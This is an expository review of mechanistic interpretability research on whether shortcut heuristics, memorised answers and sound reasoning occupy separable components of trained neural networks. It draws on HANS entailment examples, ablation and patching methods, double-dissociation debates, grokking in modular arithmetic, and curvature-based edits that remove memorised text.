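# Whether Good and Bad Reasoning Are Separate Parts of a Trained Neural Network

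## What it means for good and bad reasoning to be separate in a network

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. A neural network can score well on ordinary examples of this task and still answer that "The doctor advised the president" entails "The president advised the doctor". It is probably using the shortcut of checking for shared words, which gives the right answer much of the time because sentences that share most of their words often do entail one another in the training data. Yet the same network may get other pairs right in which word order matters. It isn't obvious that different parts of the network produce the error and the correct answers.

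An engineer could delete the shortcut and keep the sound reasoning if the shortcut occupies its own parts of the network, but if the two share the same parts, deleting those parts would wreck both. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, have found networks that seem to fit each case.

The doctor-and-president pair, one of the test cases in *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024), comes from HANS, a collection that McCoy and colleagues introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They generated pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" followed by "The actor ran". A network that relies on shared words will wrongly answer "entails" for this pair. Pairs like these are conflict inputs, where the shortcut and the correct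 rule give different answers. On agreement inputs, both give the same answer, so a network's success doesn't show which one it used.

### How a transformer reaches an answer

Most networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of a running state, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer adds to this state without overwriting it, so a later layer can erase an earlier result only by adding its negative. Attention heads carry information from one token's state to another's, so the state at "advised" can include information about "doctor". Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time. Each neuron has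 a fixed output vector, and the input determines only how much of that vector the neuron adds and with which sign.

At the end the network turns the state into logits, one score for each possible next token or, in a classifier, for each label. If one sets aside a normalisation step, this last conversion is linear, and the score of an answer *t* splits into a sum:

score(*t*) = u(*t*)·x + u(*t*)·h₁ + u(*t*)·h₂ + … + u(*t*)·hₙ

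Here x is the starting vector, h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the heads and neurons, and u(*t*) is the fixed vector that reads off the score of *t*. Each term is one component's direct contribution to that score. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) judge a head or neuron by computing the scores it would give on its own and checking whether the right token scores higher than the wrong ones.

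Removing the bad terms from the formula can change the good ones, because a term such as h₇ depends on the running state at its layer, which includes whatever earlier components added. The components' outputs are summed, but they are not determined independently. Much of the disagreement about separate mechanisms stems from this dependence.

Researchers test what depends on what in a network by interfering with it while it runs. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, its average output over a dataset, or its output on an unrelated input, and then see how the answer changes. The components that remain after researchers ablate a chosen set form a subnetwork.

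Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". One first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with its saved Louvre value. If the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and both state a location, so patching doesn't pick out components that deal only with those facts. For the doctor and the president, one would patch between a pair with the names in the original order and a pair with the names swapped, so that only the order differs.

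The direction of copying also affects the result. Copying activations from a correct run into a spoiled one tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give very different results. If either of two duplicate components is enough for the right answer, spoiling one changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test might conclude that neither matters. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) identifies the size of the patched unit and the measure of success as other choices that can affect the result.

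Steering means deliberately changing a network's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, defines the usual form as adding a chosen vector to the network's internal state to strengthen or weaken some tendency. Rai and colleagues instead multiply the output of selected components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0.

An attribution graph shows how parts of a network influenced one another as it processed a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a stand-in for the feed-forward layers made of "features", units that correspond to a recognisable concept more often than neurons do. They then trace which features influenced which others on that prompt. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, one each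 from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

### Four possible answers

A network that gets the doctor pair wrong may contain a sound mechanism and a shortcut in different components. Both add to the score, but on this input the shortcut added more. Rai and colleagues explain errors in closing parentheses in a similar way. A related hypothesis about training, called competing subnetworks, is that a network at first holds several disjoint solutions and eventually settles on one.

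Bhaskar and colleagues tested that hypothesis on entailment and came to favour a different one, layering, in which sound inference starts from the shortcut's output and corrects it. In this account, errors occur when the correction is absent or too weak.

The network may also have no sound reasoning mechanism at all. One component might respond to matching subjects, another to the word "if", and a third to prepositions. Each would follow a partial rule that works on some inputs and fails on others, and their sum would usually be right. On this view, the network gets the doctor pair wrong because the partial rules happen to add up to the wrong answer, and no single component caused the error.

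Alternatively, a single mechanism may compute who did what to whom, but become unreliable when, for example, the sentence is long or the verb is rare. Searching for a faulty part would then be a mistake, because the same mechanism produces both the correct answers and the errors.

One network could do several of these at once, with a partial rule in one place and a layered correction in another. But the four answers still imply different results if someone removes part of the network.

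### Removing a part

The basic test is to ablate a component or group of components and then measure accuracy separately on agreement inputs and conflict inputs. Both measurements are necessary because, in the HANS cases that Bhaskar and colleagues concentrate on, the right answer is always "does not entail". Damage that made a network give that answer to everything would raise its conflict accuracy to 100%, and only the collapse in its accuracy on agreement inputs would reveal the problem.

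Two toy networks show what the test can detect. In the additive one, a sound part always adds 2 to the right answer's score, and a shortcut part adds 3 to the score of whichever answer the easy cue points to. On a conflict input, where the cue points to the wrong answer, the wrong answer wins by 3 to 2. Removing the shortcut part corrects the error, because the right answer then wins by 2 to 0. On an agreement input, where the cue points to the right answer, the right answer wins by 5 to 0, and removing the shortcut part only reduces its lead to 2.

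The layered network has an overlap detector that adds +1 for "entails" whenever the sentences share their words. A second part checks word order and, if the order is swapped, adds −2 times the detector's output. With the order intact, the total is +1 and the network correctly answers "entails". With the order swapped, the total is 1 − 2 = −1 and it correctly answers "does not entail". Setting the detector to zero also removes the correction, because −2 times zero is zero. The total is then 0 in both cases, so any small contribution from elsewhere in the network would decide the answer.

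The table gives the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. A negative number is an error.

| Network | Agreement input | Conflict input |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, intact | +5 | −1 |
| Additive, shortcut removed | +2 | +2 |
| Additive, sound part removed | +3 | −3 |
| Layered, intact | +1 | +1 |
| Layered, detector set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Layered, correction removed | +1 | −1 |

Steering also affects the two networks differently. In the additive one, multiplying the sound part's output by 1.6 raises it to 3.2, enough to outweigh the shortcut without deleting anything. In the layered one, multiplying the detector's output also scales the correction, so the answers don't change.

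The layered network also shows how a component's direct contribution can mislead. On a swapped pair, the detector adds +1 to the score for "entails", so someone who read only the terms of the sum would mark it as a cause of error on that input. But removing the detector *raises* the score from −1 to 0, because doing so also removes the larger correction.

The effect of removing the detector depends heavily on the value that replaces its output. Suppose that 40% of the pairs in a dataset share their words, so the detector's average output is 0.4. Replacing its output with 0.4 instead of zero makes the totals +0.4 for the original order and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for the swapped one. The network still gets both right, but by smaller margins. A researcher who measured accuracy only on these two sets would conclude that the network doesn't need the detector. To see the harm, the researcher would also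 have to test pairs without shared words, which now get +0.4 for "entails" too.

Real models contain arrangements of this general kind. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged factual statements true or false. In each model one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved the output of these core neurons by degrees from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed. They fitted a straight line for each,

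E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is the later unit's contribution to the verdict, λ is the strength of the core signal (+1 when normal, −1 when reversed), "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. For 68 of the 81 units the slope differed reliably from zero, and for 52 it was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call those 52 counterweights: they pull against the core neurons in the undamaged model, and the pull slackens as the core signal fades. (They had picked the 81 for their connection to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may well be different elsewhere.)

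A well-known problem with ablation is that when researchers delete an important component, others often seem to compensate, which makes the deletion look less harmful than it should. Heimersheim and Nanda treat these backups as duplicates that become active after damage, and cite a case in which the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing needs to become active, because releasing a constant opposition produces the same appearance. Either way, a small drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence that the component did little.

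The toy networks don't cover the other two answers, partial rules and a single unreliable mechanism, and the test is less clear for these. If the network sums many partial rules, removing any one should change its answers on a few scattered inputs in both sets. If it has a single mechanism, damage should lower accuracy on both sets, starting with the harder inputs. The conflict inputs may be the harder ones, in which case mild damage would cause errors on them but not on the agreement inputs. Removing the correction from the layered network has the same effect.

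### Where separation might lie

So far "part" has meant a head, a neuron or a group of them. Researchers also look for separation in individual weights, in directions of the internal state, and in the route information takes through the network on a single input. A network could be separable in one of these respects and not in another.

Searching over individual weights gives the most freedom in choosing a subnetwork, but earlier work found that it can yield subnetworks whose behaviour is completely different from the original network's. Partly for this reason, Bhaskar and colleagues removed only whole attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. A "shortcut subnetwork" found by searching over single weights might be an artefact of the search.

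Heads and neurons are easier to interpret and to switch off, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that large components play many unrelated roles across different inputs, and that single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. If one head detects shared words and also helps to track grammatical subjects, ablating it damages both functions and makes them look inseparable.

Directions can separate functions more finely than components can. The running state has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a head typically works in 64 or 128 of them. Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can therefore write to parts of the state that don't overlap. By the same reasoning, a single head could write its overlap signal along one direction and its information about subjects along another. Removing the head would remove both functions, but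 a researcher could cancel one by steering and leave the other intact.

Attribution graphs trace the routes a network uses on a single input, so they can show when two prompts involve the same components but connect them differently. The method has limits that matter especially for entailment. It holds attention fixed, so it shows what information passes between tokens but not why attention went where it did. In the acronym example, the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its real effect is through attention. Telling the adviser from the advised may also depend on where attention goes. The graph also describes the stand-in model rather than the original. Their largest stand-in for a small 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on half of a set of test prompts. For any one prompt, they add correction terms that make the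 outputs agree exactly, but the two models may still compute that output differently.

### Double dissociation and Plaut's objection

Psychologists still argue over whether people reason with one system or two. Their standard evidence for separate mental parts is a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs the first of two tasks but spares the second, and another kind does the reverse. A single deficit is weaker evidence because the impaired task may just be harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a damaged knee that permits walking but not running, since running demands more of the same knee. A double dissociation seems to rule out this explanation, because each task can be impaired while the other is spared.

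The classic cases are patients with brain damage, such as two with reading disorders whom Bullinaria cites in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words and only 13% of abstract ones. The natural inference is that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* explains that this inference assumes that the mind consists of discrete components with assigned functions and that damage can impair one without affecting the rest.

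David Plaut's 1995 paper *Double dissociation without modularity* used a simulation to challenge the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules. The network, which he had built earlier with Tim Shallice, learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from the letters towards the meaning, and another ran to and from "clean-up" units, which moved a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they relied more on the clean-up units. Cutting connections from the letters impaired mainly abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units impaired mainly concrete words. This is a double dissociation, but the network had no module for either kind of word, since every word used both sets of connections in different proportions.

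Bullinaria accepts the result but disputes how it is described. He says the two sites of damage did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and whether to call them modules is a matter of terminology. He also worries that in a small network, a single unit can contribute so much to the output that it acts as a module, and random damage then produces dissociations in any direction. In his work with Chater, these dissociations mostly vanished as the networks grew, and he recommends using tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had ten units each.

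Chance may also account for part of the pattern. Malharin and colleagues simplified the design to one layer for letters and one for meaning, trained ten networks, and damaged ten copies of each. Cutting letter-to-meaning connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite. The traditional standard requires only one patient of each kind, so they count this as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, had interpreted a similar result in their own single-mechanism network as the two tails of a bell curve. Among a hundred damaged copies, finding an example of each kind is not very surprising. Malharin and colleagues' other result is harder to attribute to chance, because cutting connections within the meaning layer hurt concrete words more in nearly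 every copy. Some division of labour had developed even though the network was designed to have as little as possible.

McClelland and Lupyan's *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* reports a much starker contrast from one network that learned English past tenses. With 80% of its connections missing from the start, the network reached 75% on regular verbs and 22% on exceptions. With all its connections in place, but with the regular ending often missing from the examples it learned from, it reached 38% on regular verbs and 97% on exceptions. This warning applies more to developmental disorders than to ablation, because both impairments were present during learning and the second was not damage to the network.

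Unlike neuropsychologists, interpretability researchers can remove the same component as often as they like and compare the results with many random removals of equal size, which deals with the bell-curve problem. But Plaut's point still applies. A repeatable double dissociation shows that two sites matter to different degrees for two sets of inputs, and every input could be using both sites.

The converse inference also fails, because separate parts need not produce a double dissociation. In the additive toy network the parts are completely separate, but removing the shortcut doesn't lower accuracy on either set of inputs. The network stays right on agreement inputs and becomes right on conflict inputs, since the sound part handles both. To get a double dissociation, a researcher would need a second task that only the shortcut can do, such as reporting whether two sentences share their words.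 Chater concludes from the debate over brain damage that patterns of damage can count for or against a particular theory, case by case and alongside other evidence, but that double dissociation is not a general method for discovering structure.

### Good and bad at what

That second task also shows that whether a component is "good" or "bad" depends on the task. The same overlap detector can be a sound mechanism for reporting shared words and a shortcut for judging entailment, without any change inside the network.

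The correction in the layered network is no more reliable. It treats a swap of the two nouns as a sign that entailment fails. This is right for "advised", but "The doctor met the president" does entail "The president met the doctor", so there the correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. It would look like sound inference on a test set without verbs like "met". If the test set included them, the correction would be another shortcut, and the crude detector it overrides would give the right answer for those verbs.

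Researchers therefore settle part of the question when they choose their inputs and thresholds. Rai and colleagues divide the closing of parentheses into four sub-tasks, for one, two, three and four closing marks, and count a component as implementing a sound mechanism if it reaches 70% accuracy on more than one of them. This standard is workable but much weaker than requiring the component to be right across the whole intended range. A component that passes on two sub-tasks may add noise on the other two. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly point out that patching results hold for the prompts in the experiment but are not guaranteed to hold for others.

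## Memorised answers versus general rules

The clearest example of a good and a bad mechanism competing inside one model is probably a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they worked out how it got its answers. Addition is a useful test because there is little dispute about which answers are right, and because a network that has only stored the sums in its training data will fail on other sums, which makes it easy to distinguish from one that has learned a general rule.

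Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers for training and kept the rest as a test set. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums for thousands of epochs. At around epoch 10,000, its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of delayed jump, called it grokking.

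### Adding by rotation

The trained network adds by turning numbers into angles. The method has three steps:

1. The embedding, which gives each number its starting vector, places the number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at k × a/113 of a full turn, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. At frequency 14, the number 100 makes 12 full turns and ends at 44/113 of a turn, while 50 ends at 22/113.
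2. The attention heads and feed-forward neurons add the two angles. They do this by multiplying sines and cosines, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result here is 66/113 of a turn.
3. The output weights compare that angle with the angle of every candidate answer c, and add the cosine of the difference to c's logit. The candidate 37 also sits at 66/113 of a turn, so the difference is zero and the cosine takes its largest value, 1.

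A single frequency wouldn't be reliable. At frequency 14 the wrong answer 45 is only 1/113 of a turn away from the right one, and its cosine is 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the other four, the cosines for 45 are −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. With equal weights the right answer totals 5 and the answer 45 totals about 1.4. In symbols,

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

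where αₖ is the weight on frequency k. This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits.

Nanda and colleagues checked the account by ablation. When they deleted everything in the logits except the five frequencies, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five raised it considerably. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

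Once they knew the five frequencies the rule uses, they could measure how much of the rule was present in earlier snapshots of the network. The *restricted loss* keeps only those frequencies in the logits, so it falls as the rule becomes able to do the task alone. The *excluded loss* removes those five and measures the error on training sums. It stays low as long as the network can answer from memory, assuming that memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies and hardly depend on any five.

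Up to epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell together with training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until epoch 9,400, training and test losses barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was increasingly relying on rotation for the training sums, though this did not yet show in its test accuracy. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised part shrank and test loss suddenly dropped.

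The middle period resembles the additive toy network, in which a sound part and a shortcut both add to the score. Training sums are agreement inputs, since memory and rule give the same answer, while test sums are conflict inputs, on which the memorising part adds to the logits of wrong answers. The rule was still growing during this period, but it existed well before it was strong enough to outweigh the memorising part on the test sums.

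### A few neurons take over

Nanda and colleagues separated rule and memory by frequency, while Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a split between neurons. Their network received 40 values, each +1 or −1, and had to output the product of three of them without being told which three. It had 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 training examples and, like Nanda and colleagues' network, memorised first and generalised much later.

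At intervals during training, Merrill and colleagues deleted neurons, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, and counted how many were needed to keep the predictions the same. The count fell by orders of magnitude just as the network began to generalise. In five runs it ended at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. A standard construction for this task uses eight neurons, one for each combination of three signs, and the researchers also devised a version with six. They suspect that the network does something similar.

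The neurons that eventually dominated had unremarkable weights until shortly before the jump. Their weights then grew fast while those of the other neurons decayed. Afterwards these few neurons could reproduce the network's predictions by themselves, and the rest of the network reproduced those predictions less well than before. Merrill and colleagues concluded that two largely distinct subnetworks had competed, a dense one that generalised badly and a sparse one that generalised well. Bhaskar and colleagues later tested this competing-subnetworks hypothesis on entailment.

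The dense subnetwork did more than memorise. When Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, it got some test sums right even before the jump. Its accuracy matched the share of test sums that appeared in the training set with the two numbers swapped. On modular division, where the order matters, accuracy before the jump was close to zero. The network had apparently learned that 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 have the same answer before it learned to add, so the "bad" mechanism included a little sound reasoning.

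### Why training would drop answers that work

It is odd that a network should give up stored answers that already fit all its training data. Nanda and colleagues pointed to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training procedures include. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this into a theory with testable predictions. With weight decay, training minimises

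loss = error on the training data + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

where θ is the list of all the weights, ‖θ‖ is its length (the parameter norm), and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower the first term by raising the logits of the right answers, which makes it more confident. But that takes larger weights, which raise the second term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, training can lower the loss by moving weight from the less efficient one to the more efficient one.

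Grokking then needs a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. In a small simulation, Varma and colleagues reproduced the delayed jump under these conditions. When they made the general circuit less efficient, it never grew. When both circuits were learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

In their simulation, the rule needs a norm of 1 to produce a logit of 1, and memorising needs a norm of 2. They assume that producing a logit of w multiplies the norm by w^(1/1.2), so the penalty, which depends on the square of the norm, is proportional to w^(5/3) for the rule and 4w^(5/3) for memorising. Suppose the rule and memorising must together give the right answer to each training sum a logit of 9.

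| Logit from memory | Logit from the rule | Penalty | Right answer's lead on a test sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 155.8 | −9 |
| 0 | 9 | 38.9 | +9 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 + 32 = 36 | +7 |

All three rows fit the training data equally well. The last column assumes that, on test sums, the memorising circuit adds its logit to a wrong answer. A network that starts in the first row can cut its penalty by three quarters by moving to the rule. The mixture has the lowest penalty, with memorising at an eighth of the rule's strength. If the exponent 5/3 were 1 or less, using only the rule would have the lowest penalty. The theory doesn't settle which case holds in a real network, so a network with perfect test accuracy may still contain a weakened memorising circuit.

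The amount of data matters because a rule covers new sums without extra storage, while memory has to store each one. Suppose that memorising D sums needs a norm of D/1000 per unit of logit and that the rule always needs 1. In this model each circuit's best share of the logit is proportional to the inverse cube of its norm. The two shares are equal at 1,000 sums, which is the critical dataset size. The rule gets eight times as much logit as memory with 2,000 sums, and an eighth as much with 500.

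To check the premise, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, so they could only memorise individual answers. The norm these networks needed for a given logit rose with the size of the dataset, but it didn't in networks that had generalised. Results in both groups varied widely with the random starting point.

The theory also implied that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on a small subset of the sums. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The networks went back to memorising even though every sum in the subset was correct and they already had a rule that solved them all. As Varma and colleagues had predicted, the threshold size stayed the same across different strengths of weight decay, because the strength scales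 the penalty on both circuits equally.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and test accuracy should settle somewhere in the middle. To look for this semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six clearly showed it, and in one example test accuracy reached 83%. That is a small share, although chance differences between networks make an even balance hard to get. A network trained from scratch needed roughly 2,000 sums to reach about 70% test accuracy, but one that had already generalised needed only 800 to 1,000, which fits the theory less well. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

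They also concede that they don't know how the memorising works, though the general rule in these networks has a known algorithm. They measure memorising by subtracting the trigonometric part from the logits and treating the rest as memory. On training sums, where both circuits favour the right answer, this method tends to attribute some of memory's contribution to the rule.

### Disputes since 2025

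Competition between circuits is still a standard explanation of grokking. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it together with the reversals that Varma and colleagues predicted. The dispute is mostly about the role of weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports results that fit weight decay being a main driver of grokking, and finds that the effect of a network's depth is consistent with the kind of competition Merrill and colleagues described.

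*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay and with a growing parameter norm, and argues that this contradicts both Nanda's and Varma's accounts. The result shows that the norm needn't fall, but it doesn't show that the general rule was less efficient than memorisation. Efficiency depends on the norm per unit of logit, and a network trained without weight decay can increase both its norm and its logits. Varma and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that grokking can happen without weight decay. They guessed that gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure, also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does.

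*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that a network also learned modular addition without weight decay, and calls weight decay's role supplementary. However, that network trained on 80% of all pairs, and Nanda and colleagues had found that the delay before generalising disappears with enough data. The result is therefore weaker evidence about why a network would abandon memorised answers.

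Weight decay may matter less once a network has learned the general rule. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes a network that had grokked a bracket-matching task and kept its accuracy when training continued without weight decay. But *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay generalised, then lost that ability after about ten million steps on the same data. The efficiency theory assumes weight decay, so it doesn't predict this loss.

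These disputes leave open whether rules and memorised answers occupy different parts of a network. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, come closer to settling this by forcing a network to keep both. They mislabelled as many as 80% of the training sums in modular addition, so the network could fit its training data only by memorising the errors. Memorising them made it less accurate on new sums. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy became nearly perfect. The discarded part of the weights, run alone, still reproduced many of the wrong answers.

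Liu and Lu then tried to divide whole neurons into a rule group and a memory group. This helped much less than separating the two processes by frequency, because the rule was spread across neurons that also carried memorised errors. The clean split between neurons that Merrill and colleagues found therefore does not occur in all such networks. A researcher who could only switch neurons off in Liu and Lu's networks would have concluded that the two processes were inseparable.

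Liu and Lu knew which pattern to keep because mathematicians can write down an ideal solution for modular addition, but nobody has a comparable formula for ordinary language. It is also unclear whether large models grok. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) points out that an earlier claim to have found grokking in large language models relied on tests after additional fine-tuning and defined grokking by training loss, without held-out data. Varma and colleagues expect large models to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, but their explanation of the sudden jump requires two groups of circuits with clearly separated efficiencies and none in between.

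### Ranking weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorised text in a language model without assuming any particular rule. They mainly studied OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights and public training data.

Loss curvature measures how sensitive a model is to changes in its weights. If one moves the weights a small distance ε in some direction from a point where the loss is at its lowest, the loss rises by about

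½ × curvature × ε²

so a high-curvature direction is one in which a small nudge does a lot of damage. Earlier work had linked memorised examples with *high* curvature, which makes sense if a stored passage depends on very exact weights. Merullo and colleagues argue that this reverses when one averages over many examples. Take 1,000 examples and a direction that helps with all of them, with a curvature of 2 on each. Its average is 2. A direction that stores one passage might have a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the other 999, for an average of 0.1. Ranked by average curvature, the memorised passage ends up near the bottom.

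The full table of curvatures for 7 billion weights would have 7 billion rows and as many columns, so they used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It needs only two smaller tables, A and G, for each weight matrix W. A records which input patterns tend to reach the matrix, and G records which changes in the matrix's output would affect the loss. A breaks down into independent input directions vⱼ with strengths μⱼ, and G into independent output directions uᵢ with strengths λᵢ. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction gives a component of the matrix that responds to input along vⱼ and produces output along uᵢ, with an estimated curvature of λᵢ × μⱼ.

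The edit writes W as a weighted sum of these components, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. If the input strengths are 8 and 1 and the output strengths are 5 and 1, the four products are 40, 8, 5 and 1, which sum to 54. A 60% threshold keeps only the first component, since 40 is 74% of the total. In OLMo-2, Merullo and colleagues used a 60% threshold on two of the feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers. Ranking the components does not require a list of memorised passages, but they used known passages to choose which layers to edit.

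To test the edit, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. It did so for 99.9% of passages before the edit and 3.4% after. For well-known historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which has to train on examples of the text to suppress, reduced the figure to 6.0% for the first set of passages but only to 60.0% for the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

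The separation is a matter of degree. At one layer, before the edit, the bottom half of the directions and the top tenth were both active for memorised text and for other text. The bottom half responded 23% more strongly to memorised text, and the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

Merullo and colleagues got a cleaner result with an image classifier they had trained with wrong labels on 10% of its images. After the edit, the classifier repeated the wrong label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing the shortcut has the same effect in the additive toy network. For most of the mislabelled images, the classifier could already work out the right answer, but the memorised label had been overriding it.

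In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on smaller networks, where they could compute each layer's table exactly. They made an image classifier memorise 500 images of random noise. When they kept only about 45 top directions in the first layer, the classifier kept nearly all its accuracy on real images but got less than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, no cut-off separated memorisation from accuracy on real images. They also tested memorisation of wrong labels instead of noise images. They could separate this memorisation across the whole network if they computed the ranking from only correctly labelled images. When they included the wrong labels, they could separate it only in some individual layers.

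### Arithmetic suffers and logic survives

Merullo and colleagues then gave the edited language model a range of other tasks. The table shows its accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's.

| Task | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
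| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit impaired arithmetic more than factual recall, which one wouldn't expect if it had removed memory and left reasoning alone. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found flocks of 20, 80 and 160, but gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. The edit lowered the model's score on a set of hard mathematics questions from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same collection stayed at about 26%.

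Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised the sums, or it may calculate with precise directions that it uses for little else. Nikankin and colleagues found many partial rules in language models' arithmetic. Those rules would rely on such specialised directions, but so would an elegant algorithm. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell which they removed.

The ranking doesn't show whether a direction contributes to correct reasoning either, because it measures only how much of the data depends on the direction and how strongly. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 examples above contain sums, and that the model has a flawless adding mechanism with a curvature of 2 on each of them. The mechanism's average curvature over all 1,000 examples is 0.02, lower than the 0.1 of the single memorised passage, so the edit would delete the adding mechanism first. In Nanda's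 network, where every training example was a sum, the same mechanism would rank near the top.

Facts follow the same pattern. The edit hardly changed accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy fell by 78% on a much rarer relation, the chief executives of companies. The model must have stored both kinds of fact. If broad use protects a skill, a ranking computed from text full of sums should spare arithmetic. This is plausible because Bernstein and colleagues found that the ranking depends on the data, though their experiments did not involve a language model.

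High scores on logic also don't mean that the surviving reasoning is sound. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edit seems to improve it. The expression "False or not (True) and False" is false. The original model answered "True" and the edited one "False", but both wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true along the way. The edited model then combined this with "and False", which makes the result false whatever comes before it. A benchmark that checks only final answers would count this as a success despite the faulty step.

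### How far memorising resembles bias

Memorised answers and biased shortcuts both produce correct outputs on familiar inputs, so ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal them. Both can also hide a sound mechanism that is already present, as the wrong labels did in the image classifier.

Their errors differ, though. A network that has only memorised sums has no basis for answering a new one, so its mistakes should follow no simple pattern. A network that judges entailment by shared words makes the same mistake whenever two sentences share words but the first doesn't entail the second. The early addition network that swapped the numbers and looked up the answer falls in between, since it stored particular answers but extended them by a rule.

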